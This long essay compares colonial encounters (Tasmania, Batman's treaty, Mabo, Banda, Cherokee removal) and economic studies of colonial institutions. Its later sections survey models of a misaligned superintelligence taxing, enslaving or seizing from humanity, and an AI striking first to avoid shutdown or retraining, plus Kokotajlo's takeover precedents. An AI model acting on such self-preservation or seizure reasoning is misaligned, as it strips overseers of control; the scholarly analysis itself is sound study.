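In the raid-or-trade model, a people cannot bargain with the threat of force if the newcomers do not expect them to resist. Britain signed a treaty with Māori, who had muskets and forts, and American officials often thought it cheaper to buy land than to fight for it. Banks's evidence suggested that Britain could take Australia without doing either.

Much of what he said was wrong. The first governor of New South Wales soon reported far more people than anyone had expected. A Sydney man named Bennelong told a colonial judge that an island in the harbour had been his father's, was now his, and would go to a friend after him. By 1807 a later governor, Philip Gidley King, was calling Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil".

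The belief that Aboriginal people would not resist proved wrong in Tasmania. The history site So That We Remember points out that even if 600 Aboriginal people died there, that is fewer than three for each colonist killed. It compares this with Te Kooti's War in New Zealand, in which 399 Māori opponents of the government and 212 people on the government's side died. But the Tasmanian bands had too few people to keep losing them at that rate, and more colonists arrived every year.

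Banner thinks Britain kept its policy even after it learned more mainly because every colonist's title depended on the Crown having owned the land. The government also expected a large income from future land sales. Even most critics of the policy asked only for compensation or small reserves. In 1835 the Colonial Office told the founders of South Australia to respect Aboriginal ownership. The founders promised to do so "wherever such right may be found to exist", but then sold the land without buying it from Aboriginal people.

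Some historians give the doctrine less weight. According to Honest History's *Bain Attwood on the not so terra nullius* (2021), Attwood finds little sign that officials seriously considered Aboriginal land rights, and argues that the early court cases were about whether British law applied to Aboriginal people. Some of Banner's evidence supports this view. The first formal statement he found that the land had been uninhabited comes from an 1819 dispute over who could tax the colonists. By then the British had been taking land for three decades, so the doctrine probably did more to protect their titles than to cause the taking.

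### Batman's agreement

John Batman, a Tasmanian settler, had led armed parties in the Black War. In 1829 he attacked a camp at night and afterwards shot two wounded prisoners. In May 1835 he crossed Bass Strait for a group of investors, and in June he met Aboriginal leaders near what is now Melbourne. He came back with deeds, marked by eight men, for more than half a million acres. According to Victorian Collections, he gave them blankets, knives, tomahawks, scissors, mirrors, flour and clothing. The investors also promised a yearly payment in goods.

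The agreement is poor evidence of a fair sale. The eight men could not read the deeds, and they may have thought they were giving visitors permission to pass through. Deadly Story's *Batman treaty* notes that the same eight names appear on a second deed, for land near Geelong that belonged to a different people.

Governor Richard Bourke of New South Wales declared John Batman's land purchase void in August 1835, but not because it was unfair. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *John Batman's Treaty* gives two reasons. Batman had bought the land for himself instead of for the Crown, and buying it implied that Aboriginal people owned it. The first objection was based on the rule of pre-emption, which Britain also applied in North America and New Zealand. The government could have met that objection by offering to buy the land itself, but in New South Wales it made no offer because of the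 second. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, wrote that recognising such a purchase would undermine every land title in the colony.

*The stubborn myth of Batman's Treaty* (Overland, 2019) argues that Australians blame Batman for cheating the sellers but overlook the government's reason for rejecting the treaty. Bourke proclaimed that anyone occupying the land without permission was a trespasser, but settlers kept coming, and in 1836 he opened the district to them. The Aboriginal owners lost both the land and the promised yearly payments.

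### Whether there was anybody to negotiate with

People have often defended the lack of treaties by saying the British had nobody to negotiate with. This is partly true, because no leader could speak for all of Tasmania, let alone Australia. The bands spoke several languages and sometimes fought each other, so Britain would have needed many small agreements and could not have been sure who had the right to make them.

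Elsewhere, Britain negotiated for land even when it was unclear who had the right to sell it. On the Gambia, a chief agreed to sell the island for £7 10s a year. When other local leaders disputed his right to do so, the British envoy spent another £375 on goods to win their consent. In Tasmania, sealers had bargained with coastal bands before 1820, and Robinson later made agreements with one band after another in the middle of a war. Arthur came to think that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a fatal mistake.

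A treaty might not have saved the Tasmanians. Governors could not control stockmen and sealers far from the towns, and the settlers who arrived in the 1820s would have wanted the grassland even if an earlier governor had signed a treaty. The British were at least as hard to hold to an agreement as the Aboriginal bands. Still, the agreements that people did make show that the British could have negotiated, but after 1788 they had little reason to pay for land they were already taking.

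### The Mabo judgment

Australian law denied Aboriginal ownership until 1992, when the High Court decided a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Murray Islands in Torres Strait. Six of the seven judges held that Indigenous people had owned land under their own laws before the British came, and that this "native title" could survive colonization.

The Meriam were gardeners with recognised plots, so even the old theory that farming created property would have supported their claim to the land. The court applied its ruling to the whole country, including the lands of people who had lived by hunting.

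The judges avoided the problem that had worried Glenelg by holding that the Crown had ended native title wherever it had validly granted full ownership to someone else. Settlers' descendants kept their farms, and Aboriginal people in the most heavily settled districts could recover the least. Lavery (2015) points out that the court rejected terra nullius as a rule about property but left it as the basis of Britain's claim to govern. In 2025 the parliament of Victoria, the state that includes the land Batman tried to buy, approved Australia's first formal treaty with Aboriginal people.

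## Which conditions decided the outcome

Britain paid nothing for Tasmania and bought much of New Zealand cheaply, while in Bengal a British company taxed farmers who mostly stayed on their land. "Trade" and "conquest" are too broad to describe these differences. Four separate outcomes are more useful, although some places went from one to another.

### Four outcomes

When two societies trade on near-equal terms, either side can refuse a bad offer and carry on much as before, as Cree hunters could at York Factory. When they trade under threat, the weaker side is paid, but refusing the offer would bring war, hunger or loss without payment. When the stronger side rules and takes tribute, most people stay where they are but must hand over goods, taxes or labour. When it removes or destroys the weaker society, people lose their land and often their lives.

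These outcomes describe the terms weaker societies got, not how many of their people died. By the usual estimates, about a quarter of the Cherokee died during their removal. Central Mexico lost more than four-fifths of its people, mostly to disease, even though its government wanted them alive to pay tribute.

Counting trade under threat as ordinary trade can mislead, because someone could then cite the 368 American treaties as evidence of restraint. Grouping tribute and removal together as conquest would obscure the fact that the Spanish Crown had a reason to protect village farmland, while the British in Tasmania had none.

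### The cases side by side

The conditions in the table describe the newcomers, who were not always the stronger party. Japan, for example, was much stronger than the Dutch traders on Dejima.

| Case | Wanted the land? | Needed local labour or skill? | Whom disease harmed most | Cost of overcoming resistance | Rivals | Who paid for force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson Bay, 1670–1869 | No | Yes | Locals | High | French, then Montreal merchants | Company | Near-equal trade |
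| Canadian prairies, 1870–85 | Yes | No | Locals | Low without bison | None | Canadian taxpayers | Trade under threat |
| Siberia, 1600s | No | Partly | Locals | Low in most areas | Other tribute collectors | Russian state | Tribute |
| Aleutians, 1745–1867 | No | Yes | Locals | Low | None | Merchants, then company | Tribute |
| Sitka, 1804–67 | Only a post | Yes | Locals | High | British and American ships | Company | Near-equal trade |
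| West African coast, 1482–1880 | No | Yes | Europeans | High | Several European companies | Companies | Near-equal trade with rulers, slavery for captives |
| Tropical Africa, 1880–1914 | To rule and tax | Yes | Europeans | Lower | European states claiming territory | Governments | Tribute |
| Inland Angola, 1850–90 | No | Yes | Europeans | Low | Other caravans | Caravans | Trade under threat |
| Banda, 1621 | Yes | Little | Locals | Moderate | English and Asian buyers | Company | Removal |
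| Dejima, 1641–1799 | No | Yes | Neither | Prohibitive | Chinese merchants | Company | Near-equal trade, on Japan's conditions |
| Bengal, 1690–1757 | No | Yes | Europeans | High | French and Dutch | Company | Near-equal trade |
| Bengal after 1757 | For its taxes | Yes | Europeans | Lower | French, until 1761 | Bengal's taxpayers | Tribute |
| Great Lakes, 1701–60 | No | Yes | Locals | High | Britain | French Crown | Near-equal trade |
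| Acadia before 1755 | Only marshes | Little | Locals | High without an army | Britain and France | Settlers | Near-equal trade |
| Ohio, 1783–1815 | Yes | No | Locals | High at first | Britain | US taxpayers | Trade under threat |
| Cherokee country, 1828–38 | Yes | No | Locals | Low | None | US taxpayers | Removal |
| Black Hills, 1874–77 | Yes | No | Locals | Falling | None | US taxpayers | Removal |
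| US reservations, 1887–1934 | Yes | No | Locals | Low | None for surplus land | Little force needed | Seizure by law, sales under pressure |
| New Zealand before 1840 | Little | Yes | Locals | High | Many traders | No army present | Near-equal trade |
| New Zealand, 1840–60 | Yes | Less over time | Locals | High | None, one lawful buyer | British taxpayers | Cheap sales to one buyer |
| New Zealand, 1860–1900 | Yes | No | Locals | High, then lower | Private buyers after 1865 | British taxpayers until 1870 | Confiscation, trade under threat |
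| Mexico and Peru after conquest | Not at first | Yes | Locals | Low with allies | None nearby | Conquerors and local allies | Tribute |
| Tasmania, 1803–35 | Yes | No | Locals | Low | None | British taxpayers | Removal and destruction |

In nine of the table's 23 cases, the newcomers wanted the land itself, and the inhabitants lost most of it in all nine. In the other 14, the inhabitants mostly kept their land, at least at first, but not always their freedom. Eight of those cases ended in near-equal trade, and in all eight resistance would have been hard to overcome. Five ended in tribute, and in those resistance was easy to overcome or had become easier. The remaining case is inland Angola, where villagers were easy to rob but could leave their rubber uncollected in the forest.

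Whether people could stay therefore seems to have depended on how much newcomers wanted their land. Where newcomers wanted it, strong resistance usually only delayed its loss. Resistance mattered most for the people who did stay, because how strongly they could resist determined whether they traded or paid tribute.

The effect of needing labour is harder to isolate, because newcomers who wanted land seldom needed the people on it. Where people kept their land, the stronger party needed their labour about as often under tribute as under near-equal trade. This need gave the stronger party a reason not to drive people away, but no reason to let them refuse work.

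Rivalry among the stronger societies helped the weaker one when competitors could reach it with better prices or guns, as they did on Hudson Bay and at Sitka. It hurt the weaker society when one power could shut the others out by seizing territory, as happened on Banda and in Africa after 1880.

European farmers did not settle in large numbers in any place in the table where disease mainly harmed Europeans. But disease did not prevent conquest once Europeans could hire local soldiers. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) cites death rates of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year for British troops in Bengal and Madras. Indian troops serving with the British army there died at rates of 11 to 13 per 1,000.

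Taxpayers who would not get the land paid for most of the removals, and this subsidy made taking land more attractive. Taking could also be profitable without a subsidy. The Dutch company used its own money to conquer Banda because it expected to recover the cost from nutmeg.

### Pairs with one condition in common

The Russians needed both Aleut and Tlingit hunters but forced only the Aleuts to work, so the need for skilled hunters cannot explain the difference. The Tlingit had other buyers, more guns and larger villages, but the comparison does not show which of these mattered most.

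Banda and Dejima are better evidence about motives because both involved the Dutch East India Company. It conquered Banda but accepted confinement on Dejima only twenty years later, so its restraint in Japan almost certainly came from weakness rather than principle. Banda's nutmeg groves were also much easier to seize than Japan's mines.

British settlers wanted farmland in both Tasmania and New Zealand. Māori had muskets and forts and were far more numerous than Aboriginal Tasmanians. They got a treaty and payments, and they lost their land more slowly. Their strength affected how they lost it and probably how many of them survived, but it did much less to prevent the loss. Māori farming may also explain part of the contrast with Tasmania.

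In the Black Hills, one people's position changed within ten years. The discovery of gold made the biggest difference, but the bison were also disappearing and the army was less busy in the South.

### Population density in 1500

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002), in *Reversal of Fortune*, compared population density in 1500 with income in 1995 in 91 former European colonies. Countries with 10 per cent more people per unit of arable land in 1500 were about 4 per cent poorer in 1995. In a smaller group of 41 former colonies, countries where the share of people living in towns was 10 percentage points higher in 1500 had about half the income in 1995.

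Their explanation resembles the division between tribute and removal. Dense populations could supply forced labour and often already paid taxes or tribute that Europeans could take over. Europeans settled more easily in thinly populated places, where they demanded secure property and political rights for themselves.

A Spanish expedition to the River Plate illustrates this. It founded Buenos Aires in 1536, but few people lived nearby and the Spaniards could not enslave enough of them to grow food. The settlers starved, abandoned the town and moved upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay, where more people lived, many of them farmers. The Spaniards enslaved them and built a colony on their labour.

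The statistical result is less secure than the example. *Reversal of Fortune* uses population density and urbanisation as signs of prosperity in 1500, but *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) disputes both measures. Using a different set of urbanisation figures that covers more places, the 2010 paper finds a positive but statistically insignificant relationship between early and modern income. It also argues that the density figures do not properly measure population per unit of arable land.

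That criticism weakens the claim that rich places became poor. It does less damage to the idea that conquerors exploited labour where many people lived, because that idea does not depend on incomes in 1500.

### Settler deaths and modern institutions

In the 2001 study, Acemoglu and colleagues tried to measure how much secure property rights raise a country's income. Simply comparing countries cannot show this, because rich countries may also be better able to afford good courts and governments. So they looked for something that had influenced colonial institutions but should not affect income today in any other way.

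"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses the death rates that European settlers could have expected to explain why colonies got different kinds of government. It argues that where the rates were low, Europeans settled and set up governments that protected their property. Where the rates were high, it argues, a few officials ran the colony to extract its wealth, and later governments kept many of the same institutions. Death rates did influence decisions about where to settle. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia as a home for convicts because it expected too many to die, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

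Across 64 former colonies, a country's score on a 0-to-10 index of protection against expropriation falls by 0.61 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the settler death rate, so doubling the death rate goes with a score about 0.4 points lower. The logarithm of income falls by about 0.57 for the same increase. If mortality affects income only through institutions, one more point on the index raises the logarithm of income by about 0.94 (−0.57 divided by −0.61), which multiplies income by roughly 2.6.

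A simple comparison of scores and incomes gives a smaller estimate, 0.52. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is too low, mainly because the index measures institutions imperfectly. By their larger estimate, raising Nigeria's score to Chile's could eventually increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

### The dispute over the death rates

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. The other 36 had rates taken from other countries. Angola and Uganda, for example, both had a rate from a French campaign in western Mali. Sixteen Latin American countries had rates based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' death rates.

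The death rates also mix soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter. Malaysia's rate in the data is 17.7 per 1,000, while neighbouring Indonesia's is 170. According to Curtin, who compiled most of the figures, the soldiers in Indonesia were at war. A high rate could therefore reflect local resistance as well as climate. Albouy found that campaign rates were more common for countries that are now poor and have weak property rights, which would make the theory look better than it should.

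When he dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for campaigns and for a few rates taken from African labourers, the first-step figure shrank from −0.61 to −0.35, and its margin of error then included zero. This makes the second step unreliable, because it divides by that figure, and dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any answer.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, reply that discarding almost 60 per cent of the countries is arbitrary. They also argue that soldiers on most colonial campaigns did much the same things as at other times, and that Albouy classified the campaigns inconsistently.

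They do accept that some of the highest rates are unreliable. In one case, yellow fever killed about half of a French expedition in two months, and scaling that up to a year gave a rate of 2,940 deaths per 1,000. They now prefer to cap every rate at 250, the highest that a leading army statistician of the time gave for the unhealthiest places. They report that with this cap the relationship holds even in the 28 countries that Albouy kept. Albouy objects that the cap removes much of the variation within Africa.

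The broad contrast in European mortality seems reliable. West Africa was far deadlier to Europeans than New Zealand was, and Albouy accepts that West Africa was clearly unhealthy for them. Mortality differences between neighbouring countries are much less reliable, as is any precise estimate that depends on them.

### What these studies leave out

The index records the risk that a government would seize foreign investments between 1985 and 1995, not whether Indigenous people could keep their land in 1850. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all score near the top, although settlers or their governments had acquired most of the land in each country through force, pressure or very cheap purchases. The political rights that protected settlers' property also let Georgia's voters demand Cherokee land. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the native population in such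 places did not survive colonisation.

The mortality data also cannot explain why Britain made a treaty in New Zealand but not in Australia, because both countries have the same rate, 8.55 per 1,000. On the West African coast, death rates were high during four centuries of trade with African rulers and during the several decades of colonial rule that followed. The studies have no data on what anyone offered for land or whether the owners could refuse, so they do not directly compare trade with seizure.

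### Why the cases are limited evidence

The table has 23 rows and six conditions. If each condition were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, most of which never occur. For example, nobody can observe what American settlers would have done if they had wanted Cherokee land and also depended on Cherokee labour.

The rows are not independent either. The United States and New Zealand both inherited the British rule that only the government could buy land. John Batman fought in the Black War before he tried to buy land near Melbourne. A policy that spread from one colony to another may look like separate responses to similar conditions.

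Hindsight also influences some of the judgements in the table. The company's officials had lost Calcutta to the nawab a year before Plassey, so resistance in Bengal looks easier to overcome now than it did to them then. The most convincing entries rely on evidence from before the outcome, such as Jefferson's letters about land or Banks's prediction that Aboriginal people would not resist.

The stronger party also kept most of the records. Carlos and Lewis could reconstruct prices at York Factory because the company kept accounts, but no similar records show how Cree families judged the bargain. Reports of killings, like the manager's from Cape Grim, may leave out most of the dead. These gaps probably make seizure look less violent and sales more voluntary than they were.

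Famous cases may not be representative. Historians write more about a conquest than about villages that traded uneventfully with passing ships, so the table may understate how often people traded in peace. Small peoples who died out early may have left no record, which would bias the table the other way.

The raid-or-trade model also leaves out motives that mattered, such as Japan's fear of Catholic missionaries and the racism behind Cherokee removal. An economist could add a value for religious conversion or racial exclusion to the model, but without separate evidence of that value, the model could explain any result.

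### After the stronger party no longer needed them

No condition in the table reliably protected people once the stronger party stopped needing them. After France left the region, Britain cut its presents to the Great Lakes peoples, and only a war made it restore the presents. Even people who were still useful had little protection when their land was worth more to the stronger party than their trade, as was the case for the Waikato farmers who supplied Auckland.

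Land that nobody else wanted gave longer protection, as it did for the Cree around York Factory and the Seminoles who stayed in Florida. That protection ended when newcomers found a use for the land, as happened to the Lakota in the Black Hills. Armed strength could also protect a society for generations. The Mapuche held a frontier against Spain from 1641, but independent Chile had conquered their territory by 1883.

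Tlaxcala is the best example of a privilege that outlived its original purpose, because its royal grants lasted for centuries after Cortés stopped needing its warriors. But the Crown still had some need of Tlaxcala, since it wanted tribute and a counterweight to its own colonists.

Written agreements sometimes helped much later. Treaties did not stop governments from taking Māori and Sioux land, but descendants of both peoples used the treaties to win settlements or court awards in the late twentieth century. By then they were citizens who could vote and bring claims, and their governments had other reasons to want to appear law-abiding.

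## Economic models of a stronger AI that could trade or seize

Some scholars now apply similar reasoning to a future in which people are the weaker party. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals that people do not want. Many writers on AI safety expect a misaligned ASI to destroy or permanently disempower humanity, because nobody could stop it from taking what it wanted. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a misaligned ASI would not necessarily do this, even if it were strong enough to.

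Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, borrows from studies of human rulers and robbers, including Olson's work on encompassing interests and Leeson's on Angolan caravans. The ASI in his model gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which takes zinc that people own. He then asks what it would do as people lose one protection after another.

### Punishing theft or moving away

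Thompson first considers an ASI that people can still punish, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The ASI gains most from stealing the zinc unpunished, gains less from buying it, and loses if people punish it. It will therefore buy the zinc if it expects punishment. But people will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. If they lose 20 by punishing, they will punish a theft that takes 50 from them but not one that takes 10.

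Thompson compares this to a society that tolerates some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. Repeated thefts are a bigger problem than the comparison suggests, because an ASI could keep stealing just under 20 at a time indefinitely unless people were willing to punish an early theft at a loss to deter later ones.

Thompson next considers an ASI that is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move to a rival's territory and never come back. An ASI that cares enough about the future will instead skim, taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the resulting competition a "market for theft".

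Being able to leave for a rival ASI protects people only if the first ASI loses something it wants when they go. Zinc miners can't take the ore with them, and Georgia lost nothing it valued when the Cherokee left. The rival must also take less than the first ASI, which Thompson thinks is possible if it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Finally, the first ASI must be unable to stop people from leaving, even though it can defy every government. Russian fur traders had far less power, yet they controlled Aleut hunters by holding their families hostage.

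### One ASI with no rivals

If one ASI rules everywhere, or several work together, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson expects even this ASI to tax people but leave them enough to make work worthwhile, because it has an encompassing interest in what they produce.

Let S be what the ASI gets by taking everything at once, s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the incentive to produce, and T what it gets in each period from taxes. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, and T larger than s. If δ is the ASI's discount factor, a tax of T in every period is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The ASI taxes if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

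δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, taxing is worth at least as much as stealing only if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105. The same condition determines whether an ASI with rivals will skim, except that s is then what the ASI gets after people have left.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal to build AI systems that care only about the short term because, although such systems might be less likely to seek power, one that had power anyway would be more likely to take everything.

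The ASI never trades in this model, with or without rivals, because taking zinc is always better for it than paying. Thompson says that people avoid catastrophe, but they live under permanent tribute. He accepts that the model also covers enslavement, with the ASI as a "rational slave-owner" that would provide food, health care and education only if they raised output enough to pay for themselves. The model sets no minimum for how well people live or how many of them the ASI keeps alive. They would also be permanently disempowered, which Thompson himself mentions as one of the existential risks that worry other writers.

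### What the ASI could make without people

Thompson's condition depends on s being small, and he treats s as what the ASI could still take from discouraged workers. But an ASI that removed the workers would still have their land, mines and energy, and could run them with its own machines.

Thompson does not work through this case, but it follows from his inequality if R, the amount the ASI could make in each period without people, replaces s, while S stays at 100 and T at 30.

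| What the ASI could make without people (R) | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

Once R reaches 30, seizure brings the ASI 100 now instead of 30, and at least as much as taxes would in every later period, so taxing is never better, however patient the ASI is. People's ability to leave doesn't protect their property either, because the ASI no longer loses anything when they go. Thompson concludes that full confiscation normally requires punishment, exit and patience all to fail, but requires only punishment to fail if the ASI can do at least as well without people.

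Patience can even make seizure more likely, as it did for the Dutch company on Banda. Suppose that taxing people brings the ASI 30 in every period, while removing them and replacing their work loses it 200 in the first period and brings in 60 in each later one. With a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and seizure 40, but for a more patient ASI with a discount factor of 0.95, taxing is worth 600 and seizure 940.

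Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. The ASI might be better than people at mining zinc but still might not want to manage a mine itself, because it could have more important uses for its processing power. This argument does not rule out mining with simple machines that need little processing power, and it gives the ASI no reason to leave people any land that it could use more productively.

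The model's payoffs also never change, whereas an ASI's machines would probably improve. The ASI might tax people for a long time and then remove them once R exceeded T. Similarly, the Lakota kept the Black Hills only until miners found gold there.

### Paying in advance

Thompson's last ASI has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims to the same zinc. It can't tax them later, so it will steal any surplus it finds. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, as villagers did in Leeson's model. The ASI must then pay in advance if it wants more zinc.

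Let E be what the ASI gains from trade, I what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β its discount factor over the wait for delivery. Lending is worth βE to the ASI, so it lends if β is at least I/E. In the Angolan example, I/E was one-third. If the ASI is less patient than that, it leaves people alone, and they have just enough to live on.

This assumes that the ASI cannot force people to work. If it could force them, as the Russians forced the Aleuts to hunt, it would not need to offer credit.

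The ASI might also take back its payment. Leeson's villagers reduced this risk by asking for goods they would soon use up, while Thompson has the ASI pay in cash, effort or computing power. Like Leeson, Thompson leaves out of his model the work that people could avoid by defaulting.

Thompson also changes the ranking of payoffs here. In the single-ruler model, the ASI gains less from trade than from stealing from people who produce little, but in the credit model it gains more. He argues that robbing people who have almost nothing wastes effort, but that would be just as true of the discouraged taxpayers in the single-ruler model. The result depends on this change, because under the earlier ranking the ASI would rob people who produced only enough to live on and would never lend.

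Thompson calls this his bleakest scenario. Yet people who sell on credit get the highest payoff in the model, the same as in ordinary trade, so they do better than people whom a patient ASI taxes forever.

He also considers an ASI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop if they could define and enforce the terms cheaply enough. They would still need something it wanted and could not take.

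### Why Salib and Goldstein expect conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein model an earlier stage, when AI systems are roughly as capable as people and each side could badly hurt the other. They argue that current law makes conflict between people and misaligned AI systems likely.

A company that owns an AI system can shut it down or retrain it at any time. The company has good reason to do so if the system's goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. A system that can plan ahead would expect this and try to prevent it. It would also expect governments to side with the company, so its safest plan might be to disempower people in general.

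Salib and Goldstein give each side two options. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking brings a side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does not attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do. When both attack, they get 2,000 in total, instead of the 6,000 they would get if neither did.

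Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects assumptions that the winner can use the loser's resources, that striking first is an advantage, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that under different assumptions, attacking might not always be best.

Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to be shut down. This is also a problem for Thompson's opening case, in which an ASI obeys the law because it can profit from trade. Under current law an AI cannot own what it earns, so it could not keep that profit.

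A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. People would have to leave the AI more than the 1,000 it expects from war and keep more than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone. They can do this if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, for example by giving the AI 1,500 and keeping 3,500, but not if the attack is worth only 3,999. The AI would also have to believe that people would not revoke the right later, when honoring it cost them money.

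### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or what they own. A contract not to attack would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack. But courts could enforce ordinary sales, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every sale, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 sales, more than it could get by attacking.

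They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just increase the number of sales needed, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. An endless series of sales worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one sale to the next. This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of sales is enough. If the two sides trade ten times a year, each must value next year's gain at no less than 99.4 per cent of the same gain today. If they trade 1,667 times a year, 37 per cent is enough.

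The total of 5,001 is also misleading because, in Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in all, however much it has already earned from trade. But people who had bought a vaccine design would still have it after shutting down the AI that invented it. If both sides keep their past earnings, only future trade gives them a reason for peace, and that reason weakens as soon as either side expects to need the other less.

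Contracts do not rule out war even in the original model. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, as evidence that humans intend to cooperate.

Some writers think AI systems probably would not need the vote, because foreign companies and non-citizens can enforce contracts without it. But a government that seizes a foreign company's property may lose business from that company and others. By contrast, Congress lost very little when it broke its treaty with the Kiowa, who had no vote and could not take their land elsewhere.

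### If people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein also rely on comparative advantage. An AI short of computing power might pay people to look after its servers even if its own robots could do the work better, because controlling the robots would use chips it needed for other work. People do not need those chips to live, so both sides can gain.

But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". This is the same problem as R being larger than T in Thompson's model. People would be using something that was worth more to the AI than their work. Aboriginal Tasmanians were in this position when they used grassland that settlers wanted for sheep.

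Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40 per cent from war. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it would expect 76 per cent and people would expect 4. People might then have to accept little more than 4 per cent to avoid a war. Many Native nations were in a similar position when they sold land to the United States.

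Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain nothing from trade. They also recognise that owning property could help an AI become that powerful, since the AI could buy computing power or weapons. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and punish violations severely. They suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would still have much to lose by attacking people.

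People could enforce those duties only while they were strong enough to punish the AI. An AI that expected to become too strong to punish could obey until then, and people who foresaw this might attack first, as in Fearon's account of preventive war.

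## What colonial history is said to show about AI

Thompson, Salib and Goldstein reason mainly from models, but other writers on AI argue directly from colonial history. Some treat the fate of the Aztecs and Native Americans as a warning of what a stronger AI would do to people. Others reply that conquerors seldom took everything and that AI systems would have reasons to respect human property.

### Ricardo and Native American land

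Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, discussed trade in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who expect an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an ASI that let Earth keep its sunlight would give up only that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would need a reason to pay.

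People might offer to work in return for the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that this helps only if the ASI cannot get more value by using the sunlight differently. Comparative advantage assumes that the workers go on existing, but a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats. He argues that Ricardo likewise never showed that Europeans would do better by trading with Native Americans than by dispossessing them, because the land could be worth more to Europeans than its owners' work.

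That describes Georgia in the 1830s well. It fits York Factory less well, where the company had no use for the land, or central Mexico, where the land was worth little to the conquerors without the people who farmed it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the ASI wanting the resources people live on. He expects it would, because more energy would probably help an ASI achieve at least one of its goals a little better.

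*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post by Sherrinford, also argues that trade would not protect people from an ASI, but for a different reason. Ricardo compared trade with being left alone, so his result applies only to parties who can choose to be left alone, which horses never could. Sherrinford imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still gain by giving each country the work it does relatively best, but he would not have to share the gain with the Portuguese.

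Russian merchants in the Aleutians forced Aleut men to hunt sea otters and kept most of the profit. Comparative advantage might likewise predict what work people would do under an ASI, but not whether the ASI would pay them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquerors from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI might not need to be vastly stronger than people to defeat them. The third, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon.

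Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with more experience of conquest. The invaders knew how to recruit allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise. He concludes that an AI with a similar advantage could take over. It might advise one side in a human conflict and gradually become the real ruler.

Some readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He says he is not a historian and is still unsure how the conquests happened so fast.

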